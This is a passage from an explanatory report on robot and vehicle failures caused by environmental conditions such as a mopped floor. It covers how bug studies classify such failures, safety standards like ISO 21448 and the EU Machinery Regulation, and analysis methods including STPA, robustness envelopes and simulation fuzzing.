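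Researchers also accept wrong assumptions as bugs, as long as the assumptions concern other parts of the machine. Four of the bugs in the ROS study are labeled "wrong assumption". In one of them, a program was written for one time stamp format but received another. Three more came from differences between pieces of hardware. In one of these, a gripper turned sideways because one joint of the arm had a different top speed from the rest and the control code did not allow for that. *Understanding Misconfigurations in ROS* (2024) describes how developers have to respect the unstated assumptions of components they reuse, and how violations may appear only when the robot is in the field. For a program built on a wrong assumption, a joint that is slower than expected is much the same as a floor that is more slippery than expected, so it is hard to see why only the joint should give rise to a bug.

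Patches provide more evidence. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12 past incidents from Volvo, which runs driverless trucks at mines and construction sites. In one, a truck under a reduced speed limit was approaching the edge of a ramp that stood in for a forbidden drop. In some runs it stopped, and in others it drove onto the edge. The software searched for forbidden ground only while the truck was below a certain speed. When the truck briefly exceeded that speed, the search switched off and the edge vanished from the software's picture of the site. Someone who saw only the ramp might have blamed difficult terrain. The engineers changed the switch so that briefly exceeding the speed no longer turned off the search.

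Learned systems can get this sort of remedy without a code change. *DRARL* (2025) examines what happened before a driver took over from a self-driving car and looks for the moment when another road user departed from what earlier data would predict. In one case a pedestrian began to speed up, and in another a car that should have stayed in its lane began to overtake. The cause it identifies is outside the car, and the remedy is to train the car's driving policy further. A study that includes only bugs fixed by a code patch would probably miss such repairs. Only 31 of the 885 bugs in Liao and colleagues' collection are problems with AI models and their data, although an AI model controls every robot.

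The fact that engineers can patch a machine does not prove it was defective, however, because they can nearly always change something. If a person steps out of a doorway 10 centimetres in front of the delivery robot, the robot can't stop in time even on a dry floor unless it is travelling at less than 1 metre per second. The maker could prevent this collision by halving the robot's speed everywhere, but few people would call a robot defective just because it moves at walking pace. Ingenuity's engineers recommended better navigation for later Mars helicopters, but that does not make the original system faulty for the five flights it was built for. A patch shows that changing the machine can fix the problem, but whether the machine was defective without it also depends on whether its makers could have foreseen the condition and what they would have had to give up to fix it.

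### The wet floor in a bug database

A defect is convenient to study when people can locate it, assign it, reproduce it and patch it. The wet-floor collision meets these criteria better than one would expect from the argument for exclusion. The figure of 0.6 metres is in a particular line of the specification and probably in a particular line of code. Wetting the floor reproduces the long skid, though not the collision every time. Braking at 1.4 metres would fix the defect but cause more unnecessary stops. Assigning it is harder, because the programmer implemented the figure correctly and the person who chose it may have been told that the corridors were dry, but organisations regularly have trouble assigning ordinary bugs too.

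What the collision lacks is a violated specification, and so its place in the statistics depends on what people do next. There are at least four possibilities:

- The maker replies that the robot braked where it should and closes the report. There is no patch, and the case drops out of any study that requires one.
- A developer changes 0.6 to 1.4. The change is a merged fix to a single file, and a researcher using Garcia and colleagues' list would file it under wrong numerical values.
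- The maker adds a moisture sensor and new code to go with it. This looks like an improvement to the product, which Liao and colleagues would delete from their collection.
- The building's manager has the cleaners mop at night. Nothing changes in the robot, and no code repository will ever contain a trace of the accident.

The robot, the water and the injured person are the same in all four cases. A researcher would count one software bug in the second case and none in the others, and would not list the floor as a cause in any of them. If the developer in the second case also wrote a test that the robot begins to brake at 1.4 metres, the bug could meet the main criterion in *Robo-SWE*, because the test would fail before the change and pass after it. But the test would check only the distance at which braking begins, not whether the robot can stop on that floor, so it would still pass if someone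 spilled cooking oil. Haratian and colleagues acknowledge that passing such tests doesn't guarantee how a robot will behave.

The case for excluding the environment therefore holds for the second possibility only for some research questions. The label "wrong numerical value" is enough for a researcher studying which lines of code developers change, but it leaves out the fact about the environment that a researcher studying why robots hit people would need to help prevent collisions in the next building.

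### Recording the condition and the remedy separately

Both researchers could use the same database if it separately recorded the condition the robot met, what in the robot let that condition do harm, and the remedy. The table does this for some of the cases above and, for contrast, for a memory leak, a common programming mistake in which a program keeps taking up memory without releasing it.

| Failure | Condition met | What let it do harm | Remedy |
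|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot hits a person | mopped floor | braking distance that assumed a dry floor | brake earlier, or mop at night |
| Planning program crashes | several obstacles close by | no code for a line with identical ends | new code |
| Robot switches endlessly between two states | noisy data | states that did not allow for the noise | changed behaviour |
| Truck drives onto a ramp edge | ramp edge, with the truck briefly too fast | search for forbidden ground switched off | changed switch |
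| Ingenuity crashes | sand ripples with few features | navigation that needed texture | none for Ingenuity itself |
| Program runs out of memory | nothing unusual | memory never released | corrected code |

Whether a study should exclude the environment therefore depends on its question. A study of how developers repair code can reasonably select only the cases with a remedy in code and call them bugs, but a study of why robots fail should not leave the environment out. Wienke and Wrede's questionnaire asked how often various things were the root cause of system failures, so it should have offered the environment as an answer, even though that answer involves no defective component. Their open question partly made up for the omission, and they reported the result candidly.

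Some studies are already close to this arrangement. Timperley and colleagues categorise the fault, the failure and the fix of each bug separately, and Chen and colleagues list common repairs next to the causes in their ROS study. They mainly lack a column for the conditions in which each failure occurred. With that column, a safety engineer could gather all the failures on wet floors, regardless of whose code was involved, and compare their number with how often the floor is wet.

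Filling in the extra column takes work, and people will sometimes get it wrong. Seegers and colleagues say the reports Volvo's engineers receive are brief. They typically give the visible symptom, such as an unexpected stop, but not what happened beforehand, and the reported time can be several minutes late. The reporter sometimes adds a theory, which may be mistaken. In the ramp incident, the reporter suspected the right kind of flaw but wrongly placed it in the speed control.

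Even people who know the fix can disagree about the cause. Seegers and colleagues had AI models propose explanations for the 12 incidents, then asked two Volvo engineers, who could see the actual fix, whether any of the top three explanations identified the defect. One engineer said yes for nine incidents and the other for four. The second was stricter, since the first accepted every explanation the second did. Two people filling in the column headed "what let it do harm" might well differ as much.

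Recording the condition itself takes less judgment, provided that someone does it at the time. A bystander with no theory of what went wrong can still note whether the floor was wet, how bright the room was and how long the machine had been running. Filling in a form with a few such facts after every failure, including those that turn out to be plain coding mistakes, would also keep people from reporting the conditions only when they can't find a bug.

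## How do safety standards treat harm that no fault caused?

A record of wet floors is useful only after robots have started to hit people. Safety engineers have to act earlier, and they can't wait for researchers to agree on whether a wrong assumption about grip is a defect. The car industry has one standard for harm caused by faults in a car's electronics and another for harm that occurs when nothing is broken. Makers of other machines begin by writing down what a machine is for and how people are likely to use it.

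### Two standards for one car

Both car standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The older one, ISO 26262, covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). ISO (2022) describes the two as complementary. Engineers who apply ISO 26262 assume that the car is safe as long as it behaves as its designers intended, and they guard against faults that would change that behaviour. Those who apply ISO 21448 check whether the intended behaviour is itself safe.

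ISO 26262 would cover a collision in which a loose connection kept the delivery robot's braking command from reaching the wheels, while ISO 21448 would cover one in which the command arrived on time but the robot still slid into someone. Both standards are for road vehicles, so neither strictly applies to the robot, but the same reasoning does. The table shows how ISO divides the main causes of harm, with an invented example of each for the robot.

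| Cause of harm | Where it belongs | Example for the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical or electronic fault | ISO 26262 | a loose connection blocks the braking command |
| Functional insufficiency, including one in an AI algorithm | ISO 21448 | a braking distance chosen for dry floors |
| Controls or signals that confuse people | ISO 21448 and European design principles | a green light that visitors take to mean "walk on" |
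| Reasonably foreseeable misuse | ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 | a receptionist sends the robot across the car park |
| Weather, other people and other surroundings | ISO 21448, ISO 26262 and others | a mopped floor, or radio interference |
| Attack on the software | ISO/SAE 21434 | an intruder changes the speed limit |

The surroundings appear under both standards, presumably because radio interference can upset the electronics while rain can mislead a sensor that works perfectly.

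ISO 21448 is meant for systems that have to interpret their surroundings using complex sensors and algorithms. It excludes functions that engineers already know how to test, such as airbags and stability control. A robot with one distance sensor and one braking rule would be a borderline case, while a robot with a trained braking network would be well within the scope.

Neither standard requires that a vehicle never hurt anyone. ISO defines risk as the likelihood of harm combined with its severity. It calls a risk unreasonable if society's moral standards make it unacceptable in the circumstances, so someone has to decide how many collisions are too many.

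### From an insufficiency to an injury

ISO 21448 rests on a causal model in which harm takes several steps, and the wet-floor collision fits it as follows.

1. The robot has a functional insufficiency. It starts to brake at 0.6 metres, which is enough only where friction is at least 0.34.
2. A triggering condition activates the insufficiency. The robot brakes from 2 metres per second on a floor that a cleaner has just mopped.
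3. The robot behaves hazardously, taking 1.36 metres to stop.
4. Someone is standing 0.6 metres ahead, so the hazardous behaviour becomes a hazardous event.
5. The person doesn't step aside, and the robot hits them at about 1.5 metres per second.

ISO treats the vehicle's behaviour as the source of the harm and the last two steps only as contributing to it. This is close to the view of Avižienis and colleagues but very different from that of Wienke and Wrede, whose survey left out the environment.

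The water does not quite fit ISO's definition of a triggering condition, which is one that initiates "a subsequent system reaction". The robot reacts only to the person, exactly as it would on a dry floor. The definition fits better if the triggering condition is the combination of a person ahead and a slippery floor, and ISO allows several conditions to build up together.

Separating the steps also shows where a maker could interrupt them. In the earlier example, 4% of stops on wet floors led to contact. Suppose that in one wet stop out of five the robot is going fast enough to hit a person who stands still, and that one person in five fails to step aside. If the two are independent, both happen in 4% of wet stops. Slowing the robot reduces the first share, and a warning beep reduces the second. If the beep got half of the people who would otherwise stand still to move, contact would fall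 to 2% of wet stops, with no change in how quickly the robot stops.

A functional insufficiency can lie in the specification or in performance. An insufficient specification is wrong or incomplete. ISO's examples are an incomplete rule for the distance a car keeps from the one in front, and an uncommon road sign that the specification omits. An insufficient performance is a technical limit, such as a sensor's range, a computer's speed or the strength of the brakes. The robot's specification might be right for dry floors, but its sensor might not detect people in dark clothing until they are 0.4 metres away, slightly less than the distance the robot needs to stop.

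The wet floor could be classed as either an insufficient specification or an insufficient performance. The figure of 0.6 metres is an insufficient specification, but it would have been adequate if the tyres had kept a friction of 0.34 on wet floors, so an engineer could equally call their grip an insufficient performance. ISO 21448 covers both, and the choice matters mainly because each suggests a different repair.

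Some insufficiencies cause trouble only in combination, and ISO calls these multiple-point insufficiencies. If the robot had a camera that glare could blind and a laser scanner that missed glass, it might cope with glare and with glass doors separately, but hit a glass door when there was glare.

### When people use the machine differently

ISO defines misuse as use in a way the maker or service provider did not intend, even if the user did not intend it either. ISO 21448 covers misuse that a maker could reasonably foresee, and classifies it as direct or indirect according to its effect.

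Direct misuse can cause hazardous behaviour. Examples include a driver switching on a motorway function in a city, where it doesn't respond to stop signs, and the receptionist sending the delivery robot across a gravel car park. Engineers therefore analyse direct misuse as a possible triggering condition, as they do rain.

Indirect misuse makes the result of a machine's behaviour harder to control or more severe, without making the behaviour itself worse. ISO's examples are a driver who falls asleep while supervising an assistance system and a passenger who unbuckles in a moving self-driving car. The employee looking at a phone before the Tempe crash fits the first example. ISO notes that such cases typically involve two insufficiencies, one behind the hazardous behaviour and another that keeps the system from noticing or countering the misuse. In Tempe the software failed to predict that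 the woman would cross, and Uber had no adequate protection against an inattentive employee.

The draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021) excludes deliberate abuse from its scope, such as putting a fake hand on the steering wheel so that the system wrongly detects that the driver is holding it. This boundary is a little odd, because a maker can easily foresee that some drivers will do this. It depends on whether the user deliberately and clearly violates the intended use, as well as on what the maker could have predicted.

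### The four areas

Engineers can analyse only the scenarios they know about. ISO 21448 therefore sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether anyone has identified them.

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 2: a person in dark clothing, whom the sensor detects late | Area 1: a dry corridor |
| Unknown | Area 3: a mopped floor, before anyone asks the cleaners | Area 4: a new carpet that grips better than the old floor |

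*Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies* (Adee, 2023) describes the goal as making Area 1 as large as possible and the two hazardous areas, Areas 2 and 3, acceptably small. Engineers shrink Area 3 by searching for scenarios nobody has listed, for example with long test drives and random inputs. They shrink Area 2 by changing the system until a scenario stops being hazardous.

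The wet-floor scenario moves from Area 3 to Area 2 when someone asks the cleaners when they mop, though the robot is still just as dangerous. It then moves to Area 1 when the maker has the robot brake at 1.4 metres. This change can also create new scenarios that nobody will have tested. For example, a robot that stops much earlier may surprise people walking close behind it.

A scenario can be unknown in several ways, as Adee explains. Engineers may know of a condition but not how the system responds to it, they may not know of the condition at all, or they may know of two conditions and have overlooked the combination. The last is easy to underestimate. Suppose the robot now brakes at 1.4 metres, and the building has a ramp that drops 1 metre in every 20. On the ramp the stopping distance becomes

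d = v² / (2g(μ cos α − sin α))

where α is the angle of the slope. On the dry ramp the robot stops in 0.45 metres and on the level wet floor in 1.36, so it passes both tests. On the wet ramp it needs 2.04 metres, which is 64 centimetres too many.

The process is a loop. Engineers specify the function, identify hazards, look for insufficiencies and triggering conditions, and judge whether the system's expected response is acceptable. If it is, they plan their tests, evaluate the known hazardous scenarios, and then estimate whether the system would meet unknown ones rarely enough. If any of these results is unsatisfactory, they go back and change the function. They also monitor the system after release and repeat the process if a problem appears.

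Engineers need a criterion for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO describes the form it could take, such as one accident per a given number of kilometres based on traffic statistics, but doesn't set the number. In the earlier example, the delivery robot touched someone in 29.5 of 10,000 stops. Making wet floors as safe as dry ones would reduce that to 10. If the maker had set the limit at 15, it could then release the robot, but with a limit of 5 it would have to repeat the process.

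### Four remedies

ISO 21448 groups the possible changes under four headings: modifying the system, restricting the function, handing over authority and addressing foreseeable misuse. Adee's examples of the first three include better sensors or sensors of several types, limits on when and where a function runs, and a fallback for when the system can't continue.

The maker could fit softer tyres, add a moisture sensor or have the robot brake at 1.4 metres. Earlier braking is the cheapest option, but on a dry floor the robot would stop nearly a metre from people, and far more often. A moisture sensor would let the robot keep the short distance on dry floors, as long as the sensor detected every wet patch in time.

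Restricting the function could mean keeping the robot parked while the cleaners work, or limiting its speed everywhere to 1.3 metres per second. That is slow enough for the wet floor, but the robot would take 46 seconds instead of 30 to travel a 60-metre corridor.

On the wet floor, handing control to a person works only if the handover comes early. At 2 metres per second the robot covers 0.6 metres in 0.3 seconds, and no porter could take control in that time. The Uber car in Tempe sounded its alert 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to take control. A robot that recognised a wet corridor from its edge could stop there and call a porter to finish the delivery. Engineers call this kind of stop a minimal risk condition.

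The remedies for misuse include training, clearer controls and locks that keep the robot from accepting a route across the car park. They don't seem to apply when a cleaner mops the floor, since the cleaner isn't misusing anything. But if the manual prohibits running the robot on wet floors, a manager who runs it there is misusing it, although the robot and the floor haven't changed.

### Revisions and standards for AI

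The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 is still current, but ISO has started to replace it. According to DIN's *Road vehicles*, an entry in the German standards body's project list, work began on 14 October 2025. The second edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* entered the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026. Its published scope matches the 2022 edition's, so there is no sign yet that ISO will change the boundary between the two car standards. ISO is also revising ISO 26262, and DIN lists a draft of Part 2, on managing functional safety.

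Two newer documents deal more directly with AI in vehicles. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI components, including their training and test data. It applies to both malfunctions and insufficient performance, which makes sense because the two are hard to tell apart in a neural network. ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, gives guidance on designing and testing automated driving systems as a whole.

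ISO's committee draft *Earth moving machinery — Safety of the intended functionality* would extend this approach to earth-moving machines at several levels of automation.

### Robots that are not cars

Risk assessment for machinery in general starts with the standard ISO 12100, which is older than ISO 21448 and less concerned with software. Before looking for hazards, engineers determine the machine's limits. These include the intended use and foreseeable misuse, the people involved and their training, the space the machine needs, and how long it and its parts will last. The limits also cover the surroundings, including the temperature, the cleanliness required, and whether the machine can work in wet conditions.

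A maker who worked through that list for the delivery robot would have to consider wet floors on the first day. The limits on time are useful too. In 1991, crews of the Patriot batteries needed such a limit, requiring a restart before the system had run for 20 hours.

ISO 12100 treats misuse as foreseeable when it results from readily predictable human behaviour, such as losing concentration, taking the easiest route through a task, or keeping a machine running under pressure from someone else. Once engineers have estimated the risks, they reduce them in a fixed order. They first try to remove the hazard by design, then add guards and protective devices, and only then rely on warnings and instructions. For the robot, this means considering a lower speed before relying on a sign about wet floors.

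ISO 10218, a more specific standard revised in 2025, builds on this with one part for industrial robots and another for the applications and work cells in which companies install them. An arm that is harmless with a soft gripper may be dangerous with a blade, so whoever installs it has to assess the actual task. The robot's maker and the installer therefore share responsibility for the assumptions about use, and the installer is much more likely to know the conditions at the site.

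ISO 13482 first appeared in 2014 as a standard for personal care robots, which work close to people or in contact with them. Its revision extends it to service robots more generally, probably including robots like the one in the corridor. The standard covers hazards from the surroundings and from a robot's own wrong decisions together with mechanical and electrical hazards, while the car industry splits them between separate standards.

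UL 4600, a standard published by the American safety organisation now called UL Standards & Engagement, covers autonomous products, particularly self-driving vehicles. The maker has to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe for its intended use. The standard lists many hazards and pitfalls for the maker to address, but it does not set a braking distance or a number of test miles.

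In a safety case for the delivery robot, the maker might claim that the robot stops before reaching anyone in the corridors where it works. The maker would support this with stopping tests and an argument that the test floors were representative. A reviewer could then ask whether any of those floors were wet. A safety case therefore lets an outsider inspect and challenge K, the set of assumptions about the surroundings. But its value depends on the reviewer's competence, and a weak argument can be hard to find in a long document.

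### What European law requires

Standards are usually voluntary unless a law or a contract refers to them. From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), will replace a 2006 directive and be the main European law for robots that are not vehicles. The original date was 14 January, but the table of corrections published by IBF Solutions gives the later one.

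Under the regulation's central duty, as summarised by EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety and health at work, a company may sell a machine or put it into service only if it meets the essential health and safety requirements when properly installed and maintained. The machine must meet them both in its intended use and "under conditions which can reasonably be foreseen". Office floors are routinely mopped, so a maker of office robots would struggle to argue that a wet corridor was unforeseeable. The regulation excludes motor vehicles, so it covers the delivery robot but not a robotaxi.

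An outside body has to assess whether products in six categories of higher-risk machinery conform. According to the European Parliament, one category consists of safety components that use machine learning and whose behaviour is fully or partially "self-evolving". A braking network that keeps learning in the corridor would clearly belong there. It is less obvious from the wording whether a network that stops learning before the robot is sold would also belong. The programmed rule of 0.6 metres would not, even though it can injure people in the same way, because the category is defined by the technique and not by how far the robot slides.

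A machine with an AI safety function could have come under both the EU's Machinery Regulation and its AI Act. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, explains how an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 removes this overlap. A further act, due by 2 August 2028, will move the technical requirements for high-risk AI into the Machinery Regulation, and how much protection the new arrangement gives will depend on that act's wording. Until then, the regulation's general safety requirements apply, and makers may use standards written for the AI Act to help show that they comply.

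### Conditions that analysts don't imagine

A common objection to all these methods is that analysts find only the conditions they can imagine. Adee argues that the analyses in ISO 21448 depend mostly on expert knowledge and that ISO offers no argument that they are exhaustive. In a cause tree, analysts trace a hazardous event back to basic causes and usually treat those causes as independent, although outdoors they often aren't.

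Suppose the floor of the entrance hall is wet on 10% of days, and people rush in without looking where they are going on 10% of days. If the two were independent, both would happen on 1% of days. If rain causes both, they coincide on up to 10% of days, and an analyst who multiplied the two figures would underestimate how often they coincide by as much as tenfold. In failure mode and effects analysis, another standard method, analysts consider one failure at a time, so they can miss combinations altogether.

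Adee mentions that Volvo's system for detecting large animals could not cope with kangaroos in Australia because of the way they move. In Adee's own study of a laser-based vehicle detector, a statistical search of the data suggested that dense traffic made the detector miss vehicles. The original expert model had left out this condition. This is fairly good evidence that expert lists have gaps and that data can fill some of them.

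ISO 21448 partly anticipates the objection. It treats unknown hazardous scenarios as a separate category, requires an estimate of the remaining risk, and includes monitoring after release. These measures don't identify the missing scenarios in advance, and the risk estimate is bound to be uncertain. Still, the objection is a stronger reason to doubt that a list is complete than to avoid making one. Many conditions unknown to the people at the meeting are also familiar to others. For example, Australian drivers could have told Volvo about kangaroos, and the cleaners could say when they mop the floors.

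### An unstable line between faults and insufficiencies

The division between the two car standards is also open to dispute. ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be seen as systematic faults, which are design flaws present in every copy of a product. It treats them separately because engineers need different measures against each.

The line between a fault and an insufficiency depends on the specification, so it can move without any change to the machine. If a robot meets its specification but slides into someone on a wet floor, the collision comes from an insufficiency. If the maker then adds a requirement that the robot stop before touching anyone on a mopped floor, the same collision deviates from the specification and looks like a fault. Two companies with identical robots could therefore file identical accidents under different standards.

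Some engineers avoid the dispute by using a single model for errors of every origin. They start from a hazardous behaviour and work backwards through the machine to find what pattern of errors in each component would cause that behaviour. Suppose the robot's sensor takes 20 readings a second, and the robot travels 10 centimetres between readings. If one reading comes just as a person gets within braking distance, the margin left after stopping determines how many readings in a row the robot can safely miss.

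| Braking starts at | Floor | Margin after stopping | Missed readings it can afford |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m | dry | 19 cm | 1 |
| 1.4 m | dry | 99 cm | 9 |
| 1.4 m | wet | 4 cm | 0 |

With the original braking rule, two missed readings in a row are dangerous whether the cause is a loose cable, dark clothing or a badly trained network. The maker can set a limit on how often two misses in a row may occur and test the sensor against it. This is particularly useful for neural networks, because engineers often can't tell what in an image made a network miss someone, but they can count its misses in bright light, dim light and glare.

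The approach has limits. Engineers have to be able to read what passes between components, which is difficult if one large network turns camera images directly into motor commands. The figures in the table still depend on knowing how slippery the floor gets. Whoever repairs the robot also needs to know whether a fault caused the problem, because tightening a cable won't help the robot detect people in dark clothing.

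### Limits that suit the maker

The most practical worry is that makers will draw the limits to suit themselves, for instance by writing "dry corridors only" in the manual.

Under ISO 21448, a maker whose manual rules out wet floors still has to analyse them. ISO counts switching on an automated system outside the conditions in its manual as direct misuse, whether or not the system could have prevented it, and reasonably foreseeable misuse is in scope. The European Union likewise requires member states to protect people against the risks from "any reasonably foreseeable misuse".

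The maker is normally the first to interpret the word "reasonably", and may also have a large say in how much remaining risk counts as acceptable. A maker could even say that a building manager who ignored repeated warnings about wet floors was abusing the robot, which would take the case out of ISO 21448. An outside assessor can challenge such choices before the robot is sold, but a court may see them only after someone is hurt.

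Restricting a robot to dry corridors does make it safer if it actually stays out of wet ones, and parking it while the cleaners work may be the most sensible remedy. But if the restriction appears only in the manual and 5% of the robot's stops are still on wet floors, the robot will hit people as often as before.

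## How can engineers find mismatches before deployment?

The standards require makers to look for conditions in which a working machine becomes dangerous, but mostly don't specify how. Engineers can use the design to identify when a command would do harm, calculate how far the surroundings can change before the design fails, run thousands of simulated tests, or use past surprises to estimate how many are still to come. Each method can miss a hazard such as a wet floor, but for different reasons.

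### Unsafe commands instead of broken parts

Failure mode and effects analysis starts from a machine's parts, so engineers who apply it to the delivery robot may never consider the floor.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson has developed since 2004, treats safety as a matter of control, so an accident doesn't have to begin with a broken part. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, give practical directions for using it. The analysis has four steps:

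1. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the robot, the loss is an injury, and the hazard is that the robot is moving towards someone with too little room to stop.
2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to what, and what information comes back. The braking software commands the brakes and receives the distance to the person and the speed of the wheels. The building's manager sets the robot's timetable and the cleaners' hours.
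3. They take each command in turn and work out when it would be unsafe.
4. They work out loss scenarios, the ways in which each unsafe command could come about.

Slides from INCOSE, an association of systems engineers, define a hazard as a state that leads to a loss "together with some worst-case environmental conditions". For the robot, the worst condition is a person who stands still, so the long skid counts as a hazard even though most people step aside.

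The third step gives the following results for the braking command.

| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| It never comes | the robot drives into someone without braking |
| It comes when it shouldn't | the robot brakes hard with someone walking close behind |
| It comes too early or too late | the robot brakes 0.6 metres from a person but needs 1.36 metres to stop |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | the robot releases its brakes while it is still sliding |

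To explain how braking at 0.6 metres could be too late, the analysts need to know what determines the stopping distance. The formula includes friction, so they will consider it even if none of them knows when the cleaners mop the floor. They can then check the diagram, which will show that the braking software receives no information about friction.

The brakes could also release too soon without any fault in the sensors. Locked wheels don't turn, so a wheel sensor reads zero while the robot slides, and the software may treat that reading as a completed stop. Thomas (2024) describes a similar accident with a spacecraft. The lander's legs vibrate as they unfold, which produces a touchdown signal in mid-air. The computer's process model, its record of the craft's state, then shows the craft on the ground, so the computer disables the thruster and the lander crashes.

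Thomas (2020) lists flawed assumptions and missing requirements among the causes STPA can help engineers anticipate. But the analysis gives no probabilities, and its results depend on who draws the diagram. Analysts who leave out the cleaners will find it harder to see how information about the floor could reach the robot. Newcomers also get stuck at the last step, building scenarios. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal way of writing scenarios, partly to help newcomers and partly so reviewers can spot gaps.

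*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with two older methods: failure mode and effects analysis, and fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to its possible causes. Twenty-one students in three groups derived safety requirements for the software of train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. Each group used a different method for each system.

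| Method | Share of all requirements found | Share of requirement types found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| Failure mode and effects analysis | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA did best, but part of its lead came from the extra time. It produced 36% more requirements than failure mode and effects analysis, but only about 10% more per minute. The first column gives shares of the requirements the students found with all three methods together, not of those the systems needed, so a danger that every group overlooked doesn't lower any method's share. The experiment had only three trials per method, and the students had little experience of safety analysis, so it can't show how professionals would do.

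Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also cite a case study by Leveson and colleagues on an aircraft's wheel brakes. STPA identified hazards that an established aviation process had omitted, particularly those involving software, people and operations. The study is closer to the wet-floor problem, but it covers a single case, and Leveson developed STPA.

### How much change a design can tolerate

STPA can show that friction matters, but the maker also needs to know how much friction is enough. Engineers usually verify a design by modelling a system C and its environment E, then checking that a property P holds when the two run together. C, E and P correspond to S, K and R in Jackson and Zave's notation. In *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems*, Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues (2023) instead calculate how far E can change before P fails, that is, how wrong K can be.

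They model the environment as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. A deviation d is a set of extra steps between those states, such as a nurse pressing a key out of order, and E_d is the environment with these steps added. The system tolerates the deviation if

E_d ‖ C ⊨ P

where ‖ means that the two run together and ⊨ means that P always holds. They only add steps, because removing steps from the environment can't make a safe system unsafe. Their measure of robustness, Δ, contains every tolerated deviation that is as large as it can be without breaking P. There can be several of these, because two extra steps may be harmless separately but dangerous together.

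One case study is the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine. The safety requirement, P, is that a part called the flattener must be in place whenever the machine fires X-rays, because otherwise the patient gets an overdose. To use the machine, a nurse types "x" for X-rays or "e" for an electron beam, presses enter, waits for the message "beam ready" and presses "b" to fire. If nurses always follow this sequence, both the Therac-25 and its predecessor, the Therac-20, satisfy P, so ordinary verification shows no difference between them.

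The Therac-20 tolerates more than the Therac-25. If a nurse selects the electron beam, then goes back with the up arrow and switches to X-rays, P still holds on the Therac-20, but on the Therac-25 the nurse can fire the beam before the flattener has rotated into place. This flaw gave patients overdoses, several of them fatal. The Therac-20 has hardware that blocks the beam until the flattener is ready, which the designers left out of the Therac-25 because of its cost. When Meira-Góes and colleagues changed the software in their model of the Therac-25 to ignore keystrokes until the flattener is in place, the machine tolerated as much as the Therac-20.

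They also studied a pump that gives patients pain medicine, which must not give any after a power failure. The pump is guaranteed to meet this requirement even if a nurse changes the settings again or switches it off early, but not if someone unexpectedly unplugs it. The calculation revealed that the pump's safety depended on an assumption about the plug, without anyone having to suspect this first.

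The Therac-25 model has only five environment states and nine actions, but these allow 225 possible steps and as many as 2²²⁵ sets of steps, too many to check one at a time. A faster algorithm took less than five seconds on every case study, although its running time can still grow exponentially with the size of the models. A more basic limit is that the calculation adds steps only between states already in the model, so if the modeller never included a wet floor, Δ can't contain a step that involves one.

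For the delivery robot, the stopping formula can do the same job. Solved for friction, it gives the threshold that a floor has to meet if the robot starts to brake at distance d:

μ ≥ v² / (2gd)

The original design needs the familiar 0.34, but the threshold changes with the robot's settings and surroundings.

| Speed | Braking starts at | Other conditions | Least friction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
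| 2 m/s | 0.6 m | level floor | 0.34 |
| 2 m/s | 0.6 m | ramp dropping 1 metre in 20 | 0.39 |
| 2 m/s | 0.6 m | level floor, brakes act after 0.05 seconds | 0.41 |
| 2.5 m/s | 0.6 m | level floor | 0.53 |
| 1.3 m/s | 0.6 m | level floor | 0.14 |
| 2 m/s | 1.4 m | level floor | 0.15 |

Raising the speed by a quarter would make the robot unsafe even on the dry floor, where friction is 0.5. As with Δ, the maker could set the limits in more than one way. It could allow level floors with friction down to 0.34, or dry ramps as steep as about 1 in 6.4, but not slippery floors and steep ramps together.

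An engineer who knows the threshold can check a building by measuring the friction of its floors at different times of day, without predicting what might make them slippery. A single measurement on a dry afternoon would be 0.5 and suggest that the robot was safe.

Both calculations give a yes or no answer. In *A Framework to Measure the Robustness of Programs in the Unpredictable Environment*, Castiglioni, Loreti and Tini (2023) instead measure how far a disturbance moves a system from its normal behaviour. They treat the environment as a random process and compare the probabilities of different outcomes with and without the disturbance. In their example of a drone in a gust of wind, the control program is "reliable" if the drone barely leaves its path and "adaptable" if it returns to the path soon enough. This method suits machines that can recover from a disturbance. The yes-or-no threshold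 is more useful for collisions, because a robot may hit someone before it returns to its route.

### Generating scenarios

Engineers cannot write a formula for when a car will brake if a learned network or dozens of interacting programs control it. They instead test such systems in large numbers of scenarios, mostly in simulators, where crashes hurt nobody.

Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2022), in *Driving Quality-Guided Fuzzing*, automated the search for dangerous scenarios with a program called DriveFuzz. It starts with a map and a route, adds a vehicle, a pedestrian or a slippery puddle, and then tries variations of the scenario. A scenario that makes the simulated car crash, break a traffic rule or stop for more than a minute counts as a discovery. If none does, DriveFuzz gives each variation a score:

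score = −(A + B + T + O + U + c/m)

A, B and T count instances of hard acceleration, braking and turning, while O and U count the times the car turns more or less sharply than its steering should make it. The value m is the closest the car comes to anyone else, and c is the weight given to that distance. DriveFuzz keeps the variation with the lowest score, adds something else to it and repeats, so the scenarios tend to get more dangerous.

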